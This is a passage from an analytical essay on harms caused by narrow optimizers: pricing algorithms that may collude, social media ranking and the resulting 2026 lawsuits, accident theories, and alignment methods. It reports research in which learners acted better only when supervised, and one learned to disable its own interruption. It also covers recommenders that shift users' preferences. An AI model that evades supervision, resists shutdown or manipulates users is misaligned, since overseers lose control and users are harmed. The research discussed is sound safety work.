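The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stations did not announce when they adopted it, so Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, inferred adoption from sudden changes in each station's pricing. Stations that expected higher profits might have been more likely to adopt the software, so the researchers used adoption decisions by each brand's headquarters to help separate the software's effect from the station's circumstances.

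They found that adoption raised margins (price minus costs) only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted. Better demand prediction alone should also have helped stations with no competitors. The pattern is what one would expect if the software weakened competition.

In a 2020 working paper, Assad and the same colleagues estimated that margins rose by 9% at stations with competitors, and by 28% in two-station markets where both stations adopted pricing algorithms. These figures come from an early version of the analysis. Margins are only a small part of the price at the pump, so drivers' bills rose by a much smaller percentage.

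The study does not show that the programs taught themselves to collude. The researchers inferred adoption from prices and did not inspect the software, so a fixed rule that quickly matched a rival's price cuts might have had the same effect. According to Harrington (2024), many German stations used software from one supplier, a2i Systems. The supplier's design could have weakened competition even if the programs learned nothing on their own.

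### The law on agreements and shared data

In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the financial writer Aaron Brown (2025) objects to calling Dou and colleagues' results "collusion", asking how there can be secret agreements without agreements. The objection is weak as a point about harm, since other traders lose the same money either way, but US cartel law makes a similar distinction. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade, while a firm may generally charge a high price that it chose independently.

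The best-known US case about pricing software allegedly involved competitors sharing private data, not only algorithms learning independently. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024 the Justice Department sued the company, alleging that landlords gave it private data about their rents and leases, which its software used to recommend rents to competing landlords. RealPage agreed to a proposed settlement in November 2025 without admitting wrongdoing. The terms would stop the software from using competitors' current private data to recommend rents, and would let RealPage train its models on competitors' private data only if the data were at least a year old.

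Sharing data leaves evidence that a court can examine, such as contracts and records of who supplied what. The programs in Calvano and colleagues' experiment shared no data, and each learned from its own profits and from prices that any customer could see.

Recent state laws mostly address shared software. A New York law that took effect in December 2025 bars residential landlords from setting rents on the recommendation of software that pools information from several landlords. California's law, in force since January 2026, covers all industries. It prohibits using a common pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and pressuring another business to adopt the algorithm's recommended price. It also makes such cases easier to bring, because a plaintiff's initial complaint no longer has to rule out the possibility that the firms acted independently.

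Two shops that each wrote their own Q-learning program would probably break neither law, even if their prices rose by 20%. Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could demand a copy of each program and test it in a simulated market, which is impossible with human managers. But if investigators only cut one price and watched the rival's response, a program could look as if it were enforcing a cartel. They would also need to test price rises and unfamiliar rivals. Even proof that the programs kept prices high would not show that their owners had agreed to anything.

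## Whether the optimizer is to blame for the harm

Two shops' pricing programs might keep prices high even though the owners never agreed to do so. The cause could then be the programs, the owners who kept running them or the market that rewarded them. Most of the other cases have a similar range of possible causes. Software cannot be morally guilty, so asking whether it is "to blame" means asking what it caused. Courts instead decide which people or companies must pay.

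### Four premises

The claim that simple optimizers have caused large harms combines four premises:

1. The system was optimizing.
2. It had no general world model.
3. The harm came from the optimization and not from a bug, a user or an institution.
4. The harm was large.

A critic has to defeat only one of them to remove a case from the list.

| Case | Optimizing? | No general world model? | Harm came from the optimization? | Large? |
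|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-predicting health algorithm | Yes, in training | Yes | Mostly, through a badly chosen label | Probably, but nobody measured patients' later health |
| Evolved circuits | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Resistant bacteria | Yes | Yes | Yes, though people's use of antibiotics drives it | Yes |
| News feeds | Yes | Yes, for click predictors | Disputed | Disputed |
| Flash crash | Weakly: the sell program only kept to a rate | Yes | Partly | Yes, but only for minutes |
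| Knight Capital | Barely | Yes | No, from a bug | Yes, for Knight |
| Learned collusion | Yes | Yes | Yes, in simulations | Unknown in real markets |

Only antibiotic resistance clearly meets all four conditions, and nobody built the optimizer behind it, natural selection. Among systems that people built, the health algorithm comes closest. Obermeyer and colleagues cite industry estimates that health systems apply tools of this kind to about 200 million Americans a year, so even a modest effect on each patient could leave much illness untreated.

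The man-made cases with the clearest causes did the least damage, partly because they happened in laboratories, where a researcher can rule out other causes and switch everything off before anyone gets hurt. Software does large harm only after many people depend on it, and by then their choices are among the causes. The lack of a case with both large harm and a clear cause is therefore only weak evidence that such systems are safe.

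The size of the harm is especially hard to establish for feeds. Suppose a feed with 2 billion users causes serious depression in one user in 2,000, or a million people. In an experiment with 2,500 people in each group, the group using the feed would have only one or two extra cases on average. If 5% of people are depressed anyway, each group would have about 125 cases, and that number varies by 11 or so through chance alone. The experiment would probably find no effect, just as it would if the feed were harmless.

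The wording of the premise about where the harm came from is flawed, because "and not from" suggests that a harm has a single source. The flash crash, for example, needed both a very large sale and a shortage of buyers. A fairer test is to keep the people and institutions the same, change the objective or weaken the search, and see whether most of the harm goes away. The health algorithm passes this test, since a new label removed most of the disparity. Knight's router fails it, because no change to its objective would have replaced the missing counter. Nobody has run a proper test for the flash crash.

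### The firm as the optimizer

A more serious objection is that the system that did the harm may include people as well as the optimizer. People at Facebook chose the ranking weights, others measured the results, and managers decided whether to keep the weights. All of them had general world models. If the system includes them, it was not narrow, and feeds belong in the same category as cigarettes and leaded petrol, which did enormous harm without any software.

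Flint's test for optimization supports this view. The test is to disturb a system and see whether it still reaches the same outcome. If someone changes a feed's weights, the feed starts to raise whatever the new weights reward, and nothing inside it restores the old ones. But when a change makes people leave the app sooner, the company's staff look for another change that brings them back. Facebook changed its ranking objective in 2018 and again in 2020, but its revenue depended on people's attention throughout.

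*Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) reports similar testimony. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, Facebook's parent company, told a jury in August that Meta designed its products around how often and how long people used them, even at the expense of their mental well-being.

The challenge is much weaker where the owner also lost out. Knight's owners were plainly not trying to lose a huge sum, and the fund company that sold into the flash crash had every reason to want a better price. The maker of the health algorithm had no obvious interest in passing over sick patients, and it confirmed the problem when outside researchers reported it. In these cases the people in charge had general world models but did not apply them to the danger.

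The side effect can be profitable in the case of feeds, and of pricing programs if they do collude in practice. When it is, an outsider who sees only the result can't tell whether the company aimed for it. Defenders usually reply that the companies wanted users' attention and neither foresaw nor intended the side effect. Internal documents make it possible to partly check this claim.

### What companies knew

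The documents support the reply for the period before Facebook changed its ranking in 2018, but undermine it for the period after. Facebook's researchers reported the turn to negative posts in Poland only in 2019. Staff then proposed removing a boost for posts that the system predicted long chains of people would reshare, according to internal documents that the Wall Street Journal described in 2021. Facebook had already removed the boost for political and health posts. But according to a 2020 memo, the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, did not want to extend the removal if it would noticeably reduce "meaningful social interactions", the measure that the ranking was built to raise.

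Instagram's research on teenagers is better known and harder to interpret. According to a 2019 slide, the app made body-image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. Meta later pointed out that the figure covered only girls who already had such problems, and that it came from asking them what they thought the cause was. They may have overestimated or underestimated the app's effect. The slide is therefore good evidence that staff had a warning, but it doesn't reliably measure how much harm Instagram did.

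Meta also ran something closer to an experiment. According to a court filing by school districts that Reuters reported in 2025, Meta worked with the survey firm Nielsen in 2020 to study people who stopped using Facebook for a week. They reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project and has said that the method was flawed, because people who expected to feel better without Facebook might report that they did. This criticism is reasonable, but it would be more persuasive if Meta had then run a better study.

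Badly redacted passages in a lawsuit by Kentucky made internal TikTok documents public in 2024. TikTok had estimated that a user forms a habit after about 260 videos. When it tested a prompt that appeared after an hour of use, teenagers' average daily time fell from about 108.5 minutes to 107, and the company introduced the prompt anyway. One document listed improving public trust through media coverage as a measure of the prompt's success.

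Lawyers chose most of these documents from a very large number because they looked bad, and they do not establish that ranking caused illness. They do make it difficult to argue that nobody knew. They describe a company that changes its product, finds out afterwards what happened, and keeps the change if usage holds up. This is outer selection by managers. Even if a company's staff understand a harm, it can still make decisions based only on engagement, and in that respect it can act much like a narrow optimizer.

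This makes the company responsible, but the software is still relevant. Managers who want attention cannot choose posts for 2 billion people, and nobody at the company has read most of those posts. The ranking software selects them instead, including some that managers might have rejected if they had seen them. A full explanation must cover both why the company kept the objective and how the ranking determined which posts people saw.

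### Accidents that need no optimizer

Accident researchers offer a different explanation, in which optimization may play no part. The sociologist Charles Perrow set out one version in *Normal Accidents* (1984), after studying the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had stuck open and was letting cooling water escape. The light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the valve a signal to close, so the operators believed it was shut. A gauge reading led them to think there was too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply.

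Perrow argued that such accidents are bound to happen in systems that have both interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot easily see. Tight coupling means that each event quickly leads to the next, with little slack and few chances to intervene. A university is complex, but a mistake in one department rarely spreads quickly to others. A dam is tightly coupled, but it is simple enough for engineers to understand. A nuclear plant has both properties, so small failures will occasionally combine into a disaster however careful the staff are. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, even if they are rare.

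This theory leads to predictions that the optimization account does not make. A market could crash even if none of its programs was optimized for anything, as long as they reacted to each other fast enough. Safety devices could also cause accidents by adding connections that nobody has thought through. On 6 May 2010, for example, precautionary halts left some shares without serious buyers. Perrow would expect slower or looser connections to help more than better objectives.

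Critics complain that complexity and coupling are hard to measure before an accident, which makes it easy to find both afterwards. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which have both properties to a high degree, and found that they ran for years with very few serious accidents. Perrow himself blamed many famous disasters, including the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, on ordinary negligence by management. The theory also explains little about the health algorithm, which worked slowly, had few connections and caused harm without an accident.

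Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that safety is a property of the whole system, so parts that all work correctly can still cause a disaster together. An example is the Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999. Investigators think its legs jolted as they unfolded, and the software registered the jolt as touchdown and shut off the engines about 40 metres up. The legs moved as engineers expected, and the software followed its specification.

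Leveson describes a system as layers of controllers, which may be programs, operators, managers or regulators. Each controller has to keep the layer below it within safe limits, and it relies on a process model, her term for its picture of the state of what it controls. An accident happens when a controller fails to enforce a limit, often because its process model is wrong or because nobody gave it the information it needed. The process model of the program that sold during the flash crash contained only one fact about the market, the previous minute's trading volume. Knight's account limit could not work as a control because it was not connected to the router.

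Her theory therefore predicts harm wherever feedback or authority is missing, whether or not anything is optimizing. It gives investigators reason to examine managers and regulators as much as software, and it explains Knight far better than Goodhart's law does. But it is hard to imagine a case that would count against the theory, because after almost any accident an investigator can find a limit that somebody failed to enforce.

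Leveson's account also overlaps with the one it is supposed to replace. She adopts the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen's idea that organizations under pressure to save money and effort drift towards the edge of safe operation. Each small saving seems harmless, so the organization keeps it. This drift is a selection process that uses cost as its proxy.

The optimization account adds a prediction about who will be harmed. Using cost as the label disadvantages anyone whose care costs less than their illness would suggest. Leveson might note that the hospital never learned how ill the patients it passed over were, but that would not tell her which patients would lose. The optimization account also predicts that a stronger search makes such a problem worse even if every connection in the system stays the same. Krueger and colleagues' game provides some support for this, because learners exploited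 their effect on the future more often when the outer loop had a larger population to select from. For the flash crash and Knight, the accident theories explain more.

### How courts have placed responsibility

Leveson advises investigators to spend less effort looking for someone to blame. Courts, however, must rule on liability, and since 2026 US juries have had to decide whether social media companies are liable for the design of their platforms. Reuters' *What's the latest in the trials* (2026) counted more than 3,300 lawsuits, mostly by individuals, in Los Angeles state court alone. More than 1,000 school districts and nearly every state had also brought claims.

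The companies deny the allegations and rely partly on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which they say protects them from claims about what users post. The plaintiffs have therefore focused on design, especially autoplay, endless feeds and algorithmic recommendations. So the legal argument also depends on whether the harm came from the system or from what users posted.

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, negligent in the case of a young woman who said that addiction to social media had made her depressed and anxious. It ordered Meta to pay $4.2 million and Google $1.8 million. Under California law, negligence has to be a substantial factor in the harm but need not be its only cause, so the verdict is compatible with several of the explanations above. A judge refused to overturn the verdict in June (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google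 Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and both companies appealed in July (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026; ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

In the same month, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million after finding that it had knowingly harmed children's mental health and concealed what it knew about sexual exploitation on its platforms. Only part of that case therefore concerns anything an optimizer did. In August the judge added $567 million and ordered new safety measures. He compared the platforms to factories and the harm to pollution (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026, *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*). The comparison suits an unintended side effect, because a factory owner can be liable for smoke that nobody wanted. Meta has said it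 will appeal.

The largest case ended without a verdict when Meta settled with 52 attorneys general of US states and territories and the District of Columbia on 26 August, about a week into a federal trial in Oakland. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) puts the total at up to $17.1 billion, of which $12 billion, about 6% of Meta's 2025 revenue, is guaranteed. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. It agreed, among other things, to let teenagers switch to a chronological feed, but the agreement does not address endless scrolling. Florida stayed out because its attorney general thought the terms too lenient, according to *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (ABC News, 2026).

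Most other cases that came close to trial have also ended in settlements. A Kentucky school district was due to receive $27 million from the companies, and TikTok agreed in September to pay Alabama at least $100 million. The second Los Angeles test case was due in July but never reached trial because the plaintiff, a Florida teenager, settled with TikTok, Snap and Google and dropped his claims against Meta. In a later Los Angeles test case brought by two teenagers, Snap was the last of four companies to settle, as CBS News' *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial* reports. The terms are confidential.

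These settlements do not establish what caused the harm. *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* (Bansal, 2026) quotes the law professor Gregory Dickinson, who thinks the companies have decent defences, mainly because it is hard for a plaintiff to show that a particular feature harmed her. He believes they are settling even cases they might win, to avoid risking an enormous verdict. A trial would also have made more internal documents public. Sonia Livingstone, who studies children's use of the internet, told Huamani and Schuettler that the evidence against each feature will look weaker when researchers test it alone, because the features' combination matters. Leveson's view is similar. Livingstone's point also means that a jury can reasonably hold a company liable for its product as a whole without finding that the ranking algorithm caused the harm.

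The New Mexico judge did not restrict automatic playback, endless scrolling or algorithmic recommendations, reasoning that Meta's rivals use them too and restricting only Meta would harm its business. About $5 billion of the August settlement depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting comparable limits and payments. Both arrangements are based on the assumption that a company that gave up these features by itself would lose users to the others. If that is right, competition helps keep the objective in place, and the optimizer includes more than any single company.

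## Which alignment methods work on narrow optimizers

Courts can make a company pay for harm, but someone still has to change the software or how the company uses it. AI researchers have developed many alignment methods, which are meant to get a system to pursue what people want. Developers now use many of them on language models, and some depend on abilities that a narrow optimizer lacks.

| Method | What it needs | Does a narrow optimizer have it? |
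|---|---|---|
| Written principles and instructions | The ability to apply words to new cases | No |
| Reading the system's reasoning | Reasoning in a readable form | No |
| Tests for deception | Behaviour that investigators can compare across conditions | Yes, but questioning it is useless |
| Learning the objective from people | An objective that engineers can change | Yes |
| Penalizing changes in users | A model of how users change | No, someone must add one |
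| Choosing at random among good options | A trusted set of actions | Sometimes |
| Penalizing side effects | A way to measure side effects | Rarely |
| Shutdown | A switch, and people able to use it in time | It has the switch |
| Myopia | A short horizon in every loop, including product testing | Often only in the inner loop |
| Interpretability | Internals that people can read | Yes, if it is small |

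### Principles, reasoning and deception

Developers can give a language model written principles and train it to judge its own answers by them. This works because the model has learned from a vast amount of text what words such as "fraud" and "hatred" refer to. A news feed's ranking formula is only a weighted sum, so it cannot interpret a principle such as "do not stir up hatred" or be trained to follow instructions.

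People can turn a principle into a number, for example by giving hostile posts a negative weight. The formula will then apply the number, but people still have to interpret the principle, and the number is a new proxy for it.

Language-model agents often write out their reasoning before they act, and developers can search it for signs of bad intent. Calvano and colleagues' pricing programs wrote out no reasoning, and their tables of profit estimates contained no plan to overcharge. A monitor looking for bad intent would find none, and the owner might wrongly conclude that prices were competitive.

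Tests for deception partly carry over to narrow optimizers. In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), DeepMind researchers trained two model-free learners on small puzzles. One, A2C, directly adjusts how likely it is to take each action. The other, Rainbow, is a neural-network version of Q-learning. In one puzzle, the learners lost 30 points for taking a shortcut if a supervisor was present and nothing otherwise, and they could observe whether the supervisor was there. Both learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was absent.

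Like Ofria's digital organisms, these learners behaved better under supervision, even though they had no information about what a supervisor is. Investigators can detect this by comparing a system's behaviour with and without supervision, if they know which conditions to vary.

### Surveys as an objective

A narrow optimizer raises whatever number its designers give it, so the most direct remedy is to give it a better number. Many platforms ask a small sample of users about particular posts, train a model to predict everyone else's answers, and add the predictions to the ranking formula. Specialists from seven large platforms compared their experience for *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), and five of the platforms already used such surveys.

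One method even comes from language-model training. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, adapted direct preference optimization (DPO) for Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. DPO trains a model on pairs of outputs, one of which people preferred. If a viewer was satisfied with video A but not with video B, the training process reduces this quantity:

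loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(A) ÷ π_ref(A)) − log(π(B) ÷ π_ref(B))])

Here π is the ranker's output for a video, π_ref is a reference model's output, β is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to a number between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the ranker favours A over B more strongly than the reference does. The formula doesn't require the system to process language, so DPO works on a ranker as well as on a chatbot.

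Getting enough answers is harder. Kuaishou showed its question, "Are you satisfied with this video?", on about 0.5% of video views, and viewers clicked on it less than 2% of the time. That is at most one answer per 10,000 views. Li and colleagues therefore gave the questionnaire data its own small set of adjustable numbers in the model, so that the far more plentiful data on clicks and watch time wouldn't swamp it.

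The company tested the system for a week on 5.1% of traffic in two parts of the platform. Satisfied answers rose by 0.9% in one and 0.5% in the other, and dissatisfied answers fell by 0.7% and 1.1%. Time spent in the app also rose, by 0.4% and 0.3%. These are real improvements on the company's chosen measure, but viewers answered while watching a single video, and someone can be satisfied with each of 200 videos and still regret spending the evening watching them.

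In a later test of an improved version, *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) reports gains in "user satisfaction metrics", but the metrics it lists are retention, time in the app, viewing, likes, follows, forwards and comments. These are the kinds of engagement that questionnaires were supposed to correct for.

Ranking content by how users are predicted to answer survey questions can improve what they see. According to Cunningham and colleagues, in a 15-day Facebook test in 2020, ranking political posts partly by whether users would call them "worth your time" cut views of misinformation by 12%. But one platform's predictions correlated only weakly (about 0.2) with users' actual answers, and answers depend heavily on how the questions are worded. Changes to ranking also rarely move broad outcomes such as well-being or polarization by more than 0.05 standard deviations within six months.

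Users may give opposite answers about what they want depending on how they are asked. Milli and colleagues warned that ranking tweets by whether users wanted to see each one might reinforce echo chambers, in which people mostly see views like their own. But in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults who arranged their own news feeds said they wanted politically diverse perspectives. People may sincerely want variety in general but reject particular examples of it.

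Platforms could instead let each user choose what to optimize. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes a system by Kolluri and colleagues that uses language models to re-rank a feed by any of 78 values, such as wisdom and usefulness. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), 141 people judged which of two feeds was ranked by a given value, which is a sensible check on whether users can recognize the effect of such settings.

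Few people would probably use ranking controls, since only a few percent of users on most platforms change any. The company's default matters far more than the options it offers. When users had to switch on a Meta setting that hides like counts, 0.72% did so, but when Meta hid the counts by default, 35% left them hidden.

### Ranking by approval across divides

Bridging-based ranking favours posts that people on different sides of a divide approve of. Cunningham and colleagues report that an internal Facebook study in 2020 found that comments were usually much better when a politically mixed audience engaged with them. X uses a similar rule to decide which of its users' fact-checking notes to show.

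The best evidence on rankings of this kind comes from Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They used a browser extension to alter what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 US presidential election. They randomly assigned each person to the normal feeds or to one of five rankers, three of which had won a competition:

| Ranker | What it did | Effect on affective polarization |
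|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults and outrage | −0.042 standard deviations |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied stereotypes of the two parties | Not significant |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value | Not significant |
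| Add News | Inserted news from 95 credible and politically varied sources | −0.044 standard deviations |

Across all five rankers, polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other party shrank by 1.5 points out of 100, partly because they felt cooler towards their own party. Well-being, news knowledge and support for political violence did not change significantly.

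This evidence supports bridging less strongly than the headline suggests. Diverse Approval was the only ranker that directly aimed for approval from both parties, and its effect was too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers also tested ten outcomes. If the rankers affected none of them and the tests were independent, there would still be a 40% chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level. But all five estimates for polarization pointed in the same direction, and Piccardi and colleagues had found an effect of similar size. Both findings make a small but real effect more likely.

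With the better rankings, people used Facebook for 0.37 fewer minutes a day and Reddit for 0.2 fewer, but X for 0.32 more. The rankers reduced hostility, but people reported slightly worse experiences, mainly with the Add News and Challenging Stereotypes rankers.

All five rankers relied on language-model classifiers to label posts. A written principle can influence a narrow optimizer this way, because a more general model scores each post for it. The score is then the weak point. Stray and colleagues expect that if a whole platform ranked posts this way, people would write more constructive posts to gain attention. Some would presumably learn to sound compassionate while attacking the same targets. The experiment could not test either possibility, because it changed too few people's feeds to affect what others wrote.

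### Preferences that the system can change

Surveys treat users' preferences as fixed. A feed that can alter those preferences can improve its survey results by making people easier to please. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes predicting such changes before a company releases a recommender and penalizing them during training.

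Their method has three steps:

1. Train a model on records of what users saw and chose, so that it predicts how their preferences would develop under a different recommender.
2. Decide which changes count as safe. The paper uses two reference points: no change at all, and the change that would occur if recommendations were random.
3. Train the recommender to choose items that users would value under their current preferences and under both reference points.

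Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users, whose true preferences they could look up. A recommender trained for long-term engagement scored 7.49 for engagement, but the items users chose were worth −0.08 by their original preferences. With the penalty, engagement fell to 5.28 and the value of the chosen items rose to 6.21. Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight, but it was about 30%, which few companies would accept voluntarily.

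This method supplies the world model that a click predictor lacks, but that model can also make manipulation easier. When the researchers trained a recommender on the learned model of users without the penalty, its choices served people's original preferences even worse, scoring −1.24. The model of users also overestimated this recommender's total score across the three measures, at 7.17 when the true total was 3.36. Real users would be harder to model than simulated ones, and the researchers had designed the simulation to reward manipulation.

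A deeper difficulty is deciding which preferences should count. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories but would want to if he came to believe them. Showing him one scores −100 the first time and +100 each time after that. If doing nothing scores 0, a system that adds up his reactions at each moment gains by converting him when it plans at least three steps ahead, because −100 + 100 + 100 = 100.

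The paper compares eight possible standards and finds a flaw in each:

| Whose judgement counts | Main flaw |
|---|---|
| The user at each moment | It can reward making the user easier to please |
| The user at the end | The user's earlier objections do not count at all |
| The user at the start | It can trap people in their old preferences |
| The user as they would have become without the system | It gives up on improving how people would have changed anyway |
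| The user at each moment, with no influence allowed | It may leave the system almost nothing to do |
| The user at the next step only | It still allows clickbait and limits what the system can do |
| One version of the user that the designers consider right | The designers must decide which version is right |
| Every possible version of the user, all of whom must be at least as well off as without the system | Doing nothing may be the only option |

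The standard based on the user's initial preferences can also fail when users are wrong about what they would like. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that followed his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

General reasoners also face the problem of deciding whose preferences count, but with a narrow optimizer the choice is made without anyone noticing. Designers who build a system to optimize for clicks have adopted the user's judgement at each moment as the standard, whether or not they thought about the alternatives. Carroll and colleagues doubt that any standard is right in every situation, but they are cautiously hopeful because people often manage to help each other acceptably without a theory to settle that question.

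### Choosing at random among good options

If nobody can correct the objective, designers can limit how hard the system pursues it. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarizes Jessica Taylor's proposal for a quantilizer, which starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as the orders a firm's human traders usually place. It ranks these actions by the objective and chooses at random from the best fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities the same. If actions tie at the cut-off, the formal definition in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) divides the remaining probability among them in proportion to their original probabilities.

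The advantage is a guarantee about harms that the objective leaves out. Let γ(a) be the probability of action a under the trusted distribution. Discarding all but the best fraction q can multiply that probability by at most 1/q. If the hidden cost of an action is never negative, then:

expected cost ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under the trusted distribution

Suppose one in a million of the traders' usual orders would cause a disaster. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer has at most a one in ten thousand chance of picking such an order, even if every disastrous order scores extremely well. A maximizer would always pick a disastrous order if that order scored best. According to MIRI, Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same guarantee does better on the objective.

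A quantilizer does not need a world model to choose a single action. One participant in a discussion in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem. That is a serious obstacle for a large neural network, but a program with an explicit score can draw 1,000 actions from the trusted distribution, sort them by score, and pick one of the top ten at random.

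DPO also starts from a reference model, but it limits movement away from that model less strictly. Its underlying objective rewards high scores and penalizes moving away from the reference. The optimal solution multiplies each option's reference probability by a factor proportional to e^(score/β). At Li and colleagues' setting of β = 0.1, one extra point of score makes an option about 22,000 times more likely relative to the others, so a large enough error in the score can overcome the penalty.

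Quantilizers have serious weaknesses when a system makes many decisions, as most narrow optimizers do. If each order has a one in ten thousand chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in 10,000 independent orders is 63%, compared with 1% for the human traders. Knight's router sent about 10,000 orders every seven seconds. The risk can increase even more when harm requires a sequence of actions. If the program quantilizes each order separately at q = 0.01, a particular sequence of three orders can become a million (100³) times more likely than it was among the traders.

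The designer could avoid this by quantilizing whole days of trading instead of single orders. But the program would then have to estimate how well each possible day would turn out, which requires a kind of prediction that a narrow optimizer can't make.

The method also depends on the trusted actions being safe when a machine repeats them. Selling at 9% of market volume was not unusual in 2010, so a trusted distribution could have included it. The result will be poor if the trusted distribution contains nothing very good. The best 1% of random circuits, for example, would almost certainly have failed at Thompson's task. Where errors are heavy-tailed, as in the earlier calculations, even the best 1% may be too narrow a selection.

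### Penalties for side effects

Another way to restrain a system is to subtract points for any change it makes that its task did not require. One of Leike and colleagues' puzzles tests whether learners avoid such changes on their own. A box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest route pushes it into a corner, where it gets stuck, while a slightly longer route leaves it movable. Both learners pushed the box into the corner because they were scored only on reaching the goal quickly.

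In a puzzle this small, a designer could deduct points for a cornered box, and either learner could learn to avoid cornering it without understanding boxes. But the designer has to know about the box, and a general side-effect penalty is meant to cover harms that nobody listed.

A general penalty needs a baseline and a measure of distance from it. The usual baseline is what would have happened if the system had done nothing. For a trading program, this means estimating what the price would have been without its orders, and for a feed, estimating what the user would have been like without the feed. Someone must supply a model to make these estimates, as in the method for penalizing preference shifts.

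The choice of baseline can also backfire. Leike and colleagues point out that if doing nothing would end badly, the penalty may discourage the system from helping, or reward it for undoing its own good work. Using the starting state as the baseline and penalizing only irreversible changes avoids some of these problems. But it is hard to say whether a change in a person's political views is reversible, or how far those views have moved from where they started.

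### Switching the system off

A narrow optimizer cannot work out that someone might switch it off, so it cannot plan to resist. A Q-learning program that can only choose among 15 prices would also have no way to resist.

But training can produce resistance to interruption without prediction. In another of Leike and colleagues' puzzles, the route to the goal passes through a square where the learner is interrupted half the time. An interrupted learner stays stuck, losing a point per step until the attempt ends, and never collects the 50 points at the goal. A button off the main route disables the interruptions. A2C learned to press it because doing so led to higher scores, even though it had no information about what an off switch is for.

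Rainbow did not press the button. It uses Q-learning, which values an action by the best result that could follow it, so an interruption need not lower the value of walking towards the goal. For this to work, the researchers had to change a small detail of the program so that Rainbow recorded the action the interruption forced on it instead of the action it had selected.

Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong had already described this property. According to *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), they call a learner safely interruptible if, despite interruptions, it learns the behavior that would be best without them. Q-learning qualifies if it explores in a suitable way.

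The same property is a drawback in another puzzle, where a drink gives a few points but makes the learner act at random most of the time. Rainbow drank it because it estimated the value of each action as if it would act perfectly afterwards. A version of Rainbow that learned from its actual behaviour avoided the drink.

Most real narrow optimizers are hard to shut down because of the people who run them. Knight's staff, for example, looked for the fault while the router kept trading. Automatic trading halts do not wait for a diagnosis, but they belong with the limits imposed from outside. Owners may also depend on the system. A social media company can turn off its ranking in minutes, but it has a strong reason not to, because people tend to use the platform less without it. In the 2020 experiment with chronological feeds, time spent fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram,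 according to Cunningham and colleagues. Twitter users whom the company kept on a chronological feed for years saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users.

### Short horizons

A myopic system should have no reason to change people now for the sake of later clicks. Carroll and colleagues find that when the horizon is shortened, the system cannot learn forms of influence that take longer than the horizon, and influence that reduces clicks at first has no time to make up the loss. In the example above, converting Bob is not worthwhile for a system that optimizes only one step ahead.

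The third effect is harmful because a system with a short horizon also doesn't account for long-term harm. Clickbait gets attention immediately but loses trust later, so a myopic system keeps choosing it. YouTube experimented with longer horizons partly for this reason.

Cunningham and colleagues describe two cases that fit this pattern. When YouTube showed fewer videos it had classified as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time had fallen 0.5% after three weeks but had recovered and begun to grow after three months. Facebook removed several quality measures from the ranking for a random group of users. These users were more active by most measures after a month, but less active than other users after two years.

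Outer selection can also undo myopia. Krueger and colleagues found that population-based training led myopic learners to cooperate with their future selves. The horizon that matters is therefore the longest one used anywhere in training or selection. Platforms typically decide whether to launch a change after one or two weeks of testing, but they also judge teams by comparisons over 6 to 12 months. A ranker that predicts only the next click can still have been selected for keeping people coming back for a year.

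If the company shortened its tests to a day, it would prevent that selection but favour clickbait. Year-long tests would reveal some of clickbait's drawbacks, but they would also reward any habit-forming design that increases use within the year. A long test is safer only if it measures something besides use of the product, such as whether people are glad of the time they spent.

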